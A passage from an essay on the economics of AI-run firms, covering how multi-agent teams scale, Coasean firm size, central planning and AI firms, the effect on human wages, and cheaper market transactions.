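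Merging would tend to make the copies' errors more correlated. In a human company, a mistaken belief about customers may stay in one regional office for years. If mega-Sundar accepted the same belief from one copy, every new copy would start with it. A firm could protect itself by keeping some copies out of the merge, or by running a second model from another developer as a check. Either precaution would give up some of the single vision that Patel wants.

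Who makes the final decision also matters. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by the economist Zhong in which each person or AI in a chain of decisions may correct an error or introduce one. In the best order, the one with the highest ratio of the first probability to the second goes last. So mega-Sundar should make the final decision only where its ratio is the highest. A copy reviewing another copy's work may have a low ratio because it overlooks the same errors.

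### How well AI teams work so far

Early results on AI teams were discouraging. Imas and colleagues summarise two 2025 studies of models that are now old. Cemri and colleagues found that AI teams failed on 41% to 87% of tasks, because agents misunderstood one another, lost context when handing work over or didn't check the work properly. These failure rates alone don't show that a single agent would have done better. Kim and colleagues found that adding agents lowered performance by 39% to 70% on planning tasks whose steps had to be done in order. They also found that uncoordinated agents amplified earlier errors by up to 17.2 times.

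*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also used some older models. Performance at first rose with the number of agents and then fell, while the number of tokens used grew with the square of the team's size. One would expect such growth in tokens if every agent talks to every other, since eight agents form 28 pairs and 1,000 form almost 500,000. Performance fell most on logical reasoning tasks, where the accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B, a Meta model from 2024, dropped by about 27% as the team grew from one agent to eight.

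Toby Ord, a philosopher who also writes on AI trends, estimated the returns to larger teams of agents in *Swarm scaling* (September 2026). Imas and colleagues report that he found output grows with the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68. Doubling the team would therefore raise output by 39% to 60%, and 1,000 agents would produce 28 to 110 times as much as one. Imas and colleagues add that the estimate probably understates the value of teams because it leaves out how much sooner a team finishes.

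The experiment by Zarov and colleagues suggests that most of the benefit of using a team is speed. Their eight-specialist team scored 39.0% on a test of olympiad-level proofs, compared with 23.8% for the same model working alone. Across their benchmarks, a single agent with the same token budget as the team achieved about four fifths of the team's advantage but took about three times as long. The team helped most on knowledge work that agents could divide between them and didn't help on the coding benchmarks.

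Working together also turned out to require training. When Zarov and colleagues put two other models into the same organisation without that training, each did worse than it had alone on 12 of 16 benchmarks. Their own model gradually changed how it organised itself. In software projects, the share of hires with a lead role rose from about 1% to 11%, and these leads became the hubs through which information passed. These middle managers emerged even though the agents were identical copies and could already read any teammate's full record.

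The evidence for the largest team so far is an informed guess by Noam Brown, who discussed the Navier–Stokes proof in a September 2026 interview that Patel (2026) published as *Noam Brown*. According to Xu, Brown said that using many agents deserved at most 10% of the credit and that the success came mainly from a very strong general model. Patel's essay, by contrast, treats the collective advantages of AIs as more important than how clever each one is. Mathematics may not be the fairest test of that view, however, since a proof can depend on one very good idea.

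A large team should be more useful once the ideas exist. For example, the work of turning a known proof into a form that a computer can check is unusually easy to divide. A researcher can state each intermediate result in advance, an agent can prove it without knowing how the other agents are progressing, and the proof checker rejects any mistake before it spreads.

Much of a company's work is somewhat like this, including answering routine customer questions and testing software against a clear specification. Work is hard to divide when each step depends on the last, or when nobody can tell whether a piece is right until the whole is finished. If a tenth of a project must be done in sequence, even a million copies can't finish it more than ten times faster. Mega-Sundar's planning would be only partly easy to divide. It could easily simulate 1,000 strategies at once, because each simulation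 can run by itself, but it would have nothing like a proof checker to show which would work.

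## How large AI firms would grow

If AI lowers a firm's internal costs, Coase's theory implies that firms will grow. In his essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel notes that five hundred years ago it was practically impossible to coordinate office work across thousands of people and dozens of sites. Messaging software and staff databases have since made it routine. An AI firm could go further, because its workers would be copies that understood one another. Patel asks why such a firm would ever pay another company's mark-up.

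One reason a firm might pay an outside supplier is the cost of training. A supplier with thousands of customers could spread that cost over far more users than a firm that needs only three specialists in Polish customs law. The supplier may also own data that the firm can't get.

Size would bring another advantage, though. Erdil told Patel in April 2025 that a company with twice as many chips could run twice as many copies and also train a better model, so it would get more than twice as much work done. But this advantage goes to whoever trains the model. If an AI developer rented its best model to everyone, the developer might become enormous while its customers stayed small.

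### Profit and loss as a check

Patel uses an argument from Branwen to explain why one giant firm needn't take over the whole economy. A company plans by aiming at things its managers can measure, such as daily users, and these can drift away from what customers will pay for. Profit and bankruptcy are a slower, outside check that eventually corrects the plan.

In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Branwen illustrates this with an experiment by Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind, in which 30 AI agents learned to play capture the flag in a version of the video game Quake. The agents learned mostly from points, which gave them frequent feedback during a match, but an agent could score many points and still lose. After each set of matches, an evolutionary program therefore used wins and losses to identify weaker agents and replaced them with altered copies of stronger ones.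 The alterations included changes to how much each kind of point counted, which corrected the scoring.

Branwen doesn't think this means planning must stay small. Soviet planners would have had to solve problems with millions or billions of variables, which they had no hope of doing. Companies now routinely solve problems with millions, and Branwen sees little sign that they will stop planning more of their business.

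The outer-loop argument gives good reason to expect a giant firm to perform badly, but it doesn't show that one couldn't form. Branwen notes that a company like Sears, the American retailer, can take decades to fail. An AI firm that made a year's worth of decisions in a week could go badly wrong before the damage appeared in its accounts. And if it had no competitors, its profits would be a poor measure of its performance, since unhappy customers couldn't go elsewhere.

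The firm would also lose the prices it needed for planning. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, recall the economist Ludwig von Mises's argument that factories and machines can't have genuine market prices unless they are privately owned. A firm that owned every chip factory would never see anyone bid for one. Mega-Sundar could make the firm's departments compete, but the firm would have to invent the prices they charged one another.

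### Whether a central planner could do better

Patel, Erdil and Besiroglu had often argued in private about whether central planning would work in an economy of AIs. When Patel raised the question on the podcast, Erdil guessed that central planning would probably not be optimal, but said he didn't think anyone had thought the question through in much detail.

They agreed that some traditional objections would weaken, since the centre could take in more information and think about it with a much larger model. Erdil added that markets are useful partly because they give people the right incentives, and that incentives may matter less for AIs.

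But Erdil thought it dangerous to consider only how each of the old objections gets weaker, because the economy would change too. Besiroglu pointed out that a planner would have more to understand as the economy became larger and more complex. Patel suggested that Apple, with its present computers and staff, could probably plan the economy of Uruk, a city of ancient Mesopotamia, and might even improve it, but couldn't run today's world economy.

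A planner's ability matters only relative to the economy it has to plan. Mega-Sundar would be vastly better informed than any human executive, but it would also have to anticipate suppliers and rivals whose decisions involved much more thought than those of today's companies. Nobody has shown whether the planner's ability or the difficulty of its job would grow faster, so Erdil, who says "probably," seems about as confident as anyone should be.

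### Moving local knowledge to the centre

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig ask a smaller version of the question, which is who should own and control the parts of a business. One of their examples is a café chain with a head office and two local managers. Each manager can work to learn what her neighbourhood likes, but no contract can specify that work in advance, so she'll do it only if she expects to benefit.

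If she owns her café, she can still profit from what she has learned after falling out with head office. This gives her a stronger reason to learn. If head office owns both cafés, she loses that fallback, but head office can run the two together, which may make her effort more productive. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig show that central ownership is better whenever

λ > 1 + 3α

Here λ is the factor by which running the cafés together multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort. α is how productive that effort would be if she ran her café alone, as a fraction of its productivity if she ran the café with head office. The proportional gain from running the cafés together must be more than three times that fraction.

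The three comes from the Shapley value, a standard rule for dividing gains that averages what each party adds across every order in which the parties could join. Under this rule, her work with head office gets a weight of one sixth and her work alone one half. Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive if λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2, which is the same as λ > 1 + 3α.

If she could achieve 20% as much alone, joint direction would have to make her effort more than 60% more productive, but any gain would be enough if she could achieve nothing alone. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because central ownership also encourages head office to invest more, which can make central ownership the better arrangement even when λ is lower.

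All this assumes that head office can use what a café's manager knows. If it can't, as Hayek would have expected, the café is of little use to head office without her, joint direction adds nothing, and she should own the café. AI would give head office access to more of that knowledge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give the example of a shopkeeper who knows that a customer is loyal to peppermint ice cream. Walmart's analysts can now find such preferences remotely in sales records.

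Head office also needs enough attention to use the information. With N cafés, of which it can process only K, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

Suppose there are 100 cafés and α is 0.2. If head office can keep track of only 50, λ must be more than about 2.4. If AI lets it keep track of all 100, a λ of 1.2 is enough.

The case for central control could be even stronger in a fully automated firm. Managers in this framework need a stake in the business to make an effort, while a copy of mega-Sundar might work hard without one, though this again assumes that the copy wants what the company wants.

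Software has centralised decisions before. In the 1980s the head office of Mrs. Fields Cookies used it to tell each shop when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also report that the four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Chains had other reasons to grow over that period, so this is weaker evidence than the Mrs. Fields example.

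Several forces would still favour local decisions. Some knowledge is hard to record, including how to read a face and what to do in rare situations with little data. Distance matters too, since a rover on Mars can't wait minutes for instructions, and even a small delay can be costly in financial trading. AIs will also meet situations that nobody foresaw when writing their instructions. And people may insist on a human judge or pilot, or pass laws that block mergers and restrict data pooling. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect such cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy.

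Not all of these forces would limit the size of firms. The Mars rover makes its own decisions but still belongs to NASA. An AI firm could likewise let a copy act alone where messages would be too slow, and remain a single company. Competition law would be a more direct obstacle.

### Why skill alone wouldn't make firms larger

Imas and colleagues, whose *Organizing Intelligence* models firms that can employ both people and AIs, separate two abilities that are easy to confuse. Competence is how good workers are at their tasks. Coordination is how well they work together, and it determines how output per worker changes as a firm grows. In the example that Imas and colleagues use,

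output per worker = L × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(c − 1)

where L is competence, m is the number of workers and c is their average coordination. The middle factor is the benefit of dividing up the work, which rises quickly in a small firm and then levels off. The last factor is the cost of having more colleagues to deal with, and it shrinks output per worker as the firm grows if c is below 1. Output per worker peaks at

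best size = 1.75/(1 − c) − 1

With coordination of 0.75, the best firm size is 6 workers. At 0.9 it is 16.5, and at 0.99 it is 174. Once coordination reaches 1, there is no upper limit, because a larger firm always produces more per worker. A modest improvement in how AIs work together could therefore make firms much larger if coordination were already close to 1.

Competence doesn't appear in the formula for best size. In the example, coders in a firm of six produce about 5.0 units each, while those in a firm of twelve produce about 4.8. If everyone became ten times as competent, the figures would be about 50 and 48, and two firms of six would still produce more than one firm of twelve. By this reasoning, a company of AI geniuses who worked together no better than people do would be no larger than a human one. This supports Patel's view that collective abilities matter more than individual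 ones, at least for the size of firms.

The number 1.75 is only illustrative, so the sizes shouldn't be taken literally. Ord's estimate of the returns to larger teams is a power of 0.48 to 0.68. For large firms in this example, that power equals c, so the estimate would give a best size of between two and five agents. Imas and colleagues think current AI should make firms smaller, and they cite a finding that startups built around AI employ 25% fewer people than others founded at the same time. That figure leaves out AI agents, so it doesn't show whether the whole workforce is smaller.

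Demand also limits how large firms grow. Imas and colleagues imagine a deep market, where buyers take any quantity at the same price, and a niche market, where the price falls to zero once firms sell 200 units. If AI coordination rises above 1, a single giant firm takes over the deep market. It can't sell enough in the niche market to benefit fully from its scale, so smaller firms survive there, including some that employ people. If coordination keeps improving, even the giant firm may eventually shrink, because fewer agents can make everything its customers will buy. Imas and colleagues say that in practice, regulation, competition between AI providers and shortages of capacity would probably prevent a single firm from taking over.

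### Human wages and jobs in the same example

The example economy has fourteen people: six coders, six writers and two coordinators, who are poor at both coding and writing but good at helping others work together. Before AI arrives, each coder and writer earns 4.15 times what it costs to run one AI copy, and each coordinator earns 2.41 times that cost.

Then firms get an AI about as competent and as good at coordinating as an average person. Everyone keeps a job, but coders and writers now earn 2.90 and coordinators 1.30, because the AI's output lowers prices and makes human skills less scarce. If the AI becomes more competent than anyone but no better at coordinating, wages fall to 0.39 for coders and writers and 0.48 for coordinators. Coordinators now earn more than coders and writers because they can help very capable AIs work together.

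They lose that advantage if AI coordination passes the threshold. If the AI's other skills remain modest, some coordinators become unemployed, but all the coders and writers still have work. If the AI is better than people at everything, both coordinators lose their jobs, and the coders and writers remain employed in the niche market. They can compete because they accept less than an AI copy costs and could earn only 0.25 outside these firms.

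Imas and colleagues also raise the outside wage to 1, so that a person costs at least as much as a copy, and compare two ways people could lose their jobs. If the AI slowly gets better at its tasks, a firm that employs both people and AIs replaces its coders and writers a few at a time. If the AI instead gets better at coordination, all twelve keep their jobs until its coordination reaches about 0.85. Then all-AI firms become cheaper than the human ones, and all twelve lose their jobs at once.

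The second path is more relevant to Patel's essay, since the jobs disappear when new AI firms undercut human employers. Anyone watching for a gradual decline in employment at existing companies would get little warning.

Imas and colleagues stress that these scenarios follow from their assumptions and are not forecasts. They also do not consider what would happen to the remaining jobs if superintelligent AI kept improving.

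### If markets become cheaper too

Coase compared the cost of coordinating inside a firm with the cost of dealing with other firms. So far only the first has fallen, but AI could lower the second too. In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to reduce the costs of searching, communicating and making contracts. Horton, Shahidi and colleagues (2025) explain in workshop slides on the same work that many transaction costs are labour costs. People have to read tenders, check references and negotiate contracts, and AI could do all of this cheaply.

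Suppose a job costs $100 to organise inside a firm and $120 to arrange with a supplier, and the work itself costs the same either way. The firm will do the job itself. If AI cuts the first cost to $10 and the second to $6, the firm will buy from the supplier instead, and so shrink, even though its own coordination costs have fallen by 90%. Patel's essay makes a good case that the cost of organising work inside a firm would fall a long way. To conclude that firms would grow, he also needs to show that the cost of using markets would fall by less.

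Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, make the case for smaller firms. They founded Mantix, which builds infrastructure for businesses using AI agents, so they have an interest in the outcome. They argue that connecting many separate software services used to be expensive because each pair might need its own link. With 100 services, that could mean 4,950 links, but only 100 are needed if every service follows one shared protocol. A company could then keep a thin layer that turns requests into tasks, and buy the work from many small specialists.

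This arrangement would be stable only if the effort of checking a task grew more slowly than the number of suppliers involved in it. That seems plausible when each supplier's work can be tested separately, but less so when a fault might come from the way several suppliers' work fits together and each blames the others.

Klein and Wieczorek expect firms to shrink most where knowledge changes quickly, because an outside specialist can spread the cost of keeping up across many clients. They expect less change, or even consolidation, in industries with stable knowledge, expensive equipment or strong network effects (where a service becomes more useful as more people join). They also acknowledge that the companies supplying the AI models could become very large.

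Markets would also have new problems. Shahidi and colleagues mention congestion, which could occur if every supplier's agent applied for every contract, and tactics that make prices hard to compare. They regard the overall effect on welfare as an open empirical question.

Some kinds of work may remain more expensive to buy on the market than to do inside the firm because firms can't fully trust their suppliers. Copies of an AI inside a firm can share everything they know, but a firm that shared as much with a supplier might give away its trade secrets. AI firms would therefore probably buy standard work that they can check easily and keep work that draws on private knowledge inside. Some firms could become much larger than today's companies while many others became smaller, so the average firm size would not describe either group well.

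### Who would buy the output

Readers of Patel's essay asked who would buy anything if AI firms employed nobody. Whatever a firm earns goes to someone, so if less went to workers, more would go to the owners of chips, land and companies, who could spend it, invest it or pay it in tax. AI firms would also buy a great deal from one another. Total demand could hold up even if most people had little to spend, but firms would make different things, and Google's advertising business might do badly.

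Erdil and Besiroglu have argued that people would want much more than they have now, including kinds of products that nobody sells yet. They told Patel that economists often ask how much better a haircut or a restaurant meal could get. Erdil thinks this is the wrong kind of objection to a claim about growth of 30% a year instead of 3%. Output would grow about 14-fold in ten years at 30%, or in roughly ninety years at 3%, and few economists would rule out the slower growth because of limits on how good haircuts can get.

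That is a reasonable reply to anyone who thinks people will run out of things to want, but it doesn't help a coder who has lost her wages and owns no shares. She may want the new products, but she could buy them only if somebody gave her part of what the AI firms earned.
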